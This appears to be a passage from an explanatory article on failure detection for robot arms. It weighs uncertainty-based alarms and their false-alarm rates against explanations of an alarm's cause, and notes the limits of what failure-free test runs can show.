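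A robot that stops too readily also gives up on tasks it would have completed. In a simulation described in *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (2026), a program that had to push a T-shaped block into position succeeded in 62.7% of 1,000 runs. With a very strict limit on uncertainty, it abandoned 87.8% of the runs and succeeded in 91.0% of the rest, so its total successes fell from 627 to about 111.

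Even a moderate false alarm rate could tire an operator. Suppose the bowl arm fails in 50 of 1,000 runs, and its alarm matches the Munich team's average detection and false alarm rates. It would catch about 32 of the failures, but it would also go off in about 180 of the 950 successful runs, so roughly six out of seven alarms would be false. The false alarm rate would probably be lower in familiar scenes, but an operator who keeps finding nothing wrong may start to ignore the alarm.

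### Why the cause still matters

Defenders of explanation can accept that operators need warnings and still argue that operators need to know what caused them. If the Munich robot's alarm stops the bowl arm, the operator still doesn't know why. A high score means that two networks disagree, but it doesn't show whether the cup, the plate or something else in the scene caused the disagreement.

The Munich researchers handle some cases by demonstrating the movement and retraining the robot. This works if the robot lacks training for the situation, but it wastes time if someone only needs to move the cup, and it won't repair a faulty camera. Das and colleagues' results suggest that people find the fault more reliably when they also get a reason.

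Giving operators the reason for an alarm could also make false alarms less disruptive. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues added background objects such as fruit or a pan to create unfamiliar scenes for the real arm. An operator who knew that a pan in the background had triggered the alarm could tell the arm to continue. An engineer might find such a cause by masking the pan in the camera image and checking whether the two networks then agree.

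Some of this work does not include human operators. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) estimates uncertainty from a single network, up to about 50 times faster than with two networks. In its tests, the robot hands the most uncertain situations to a more capable policy that stands in for a human helper. That policy can take over without an explanation, but a person who was just busy with another task may need one.

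Warnings based on disagreement can also miss an error that both networks share. The Munich team's two copies start from the same pre-trained model and learn from the same examples. If all those examples showed the plate in one place, both copies might agree on carrying the bowl there even after someone had moved the plate. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that a scene can look simple at the start and still be hard for the robot, for instance because of complicated contact between objects.

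Testing should catch such errors if they are common, but it says little about rare ones. If an arm completes $n$ independent test runs without failing, the highest failure rate $p$ that the result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 perfect runs, the arm could still fail once in every 1,000. At that rate, an arm that moves 1,000 bowls a day would average one failure a day. This estimate also holds only if the tests resemble the work. If nobody reached into the arm's path during the 3,000 runs, operators can't tell from them what the arm will do when someone does.

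Knowing why a robot failed once can help an engineer predict similar failures. An engineer who learns that a robot arm hit a glass because its camera can't detect transparent objects can keep the arm away from other transparent objects, such as clear bottles, before it hits them. The cause also matters after an accident, when someone has to decide who is responsible. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* lists debugging and determining liability among the usual purposes of explaining a robot's plans.

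CW-Net's cyclist case shows that an explanation can reveal a fault that a test would miss. The car would have passed a braking test because its backup system stopped it every time, but the display gave the driver a reason to be careful.
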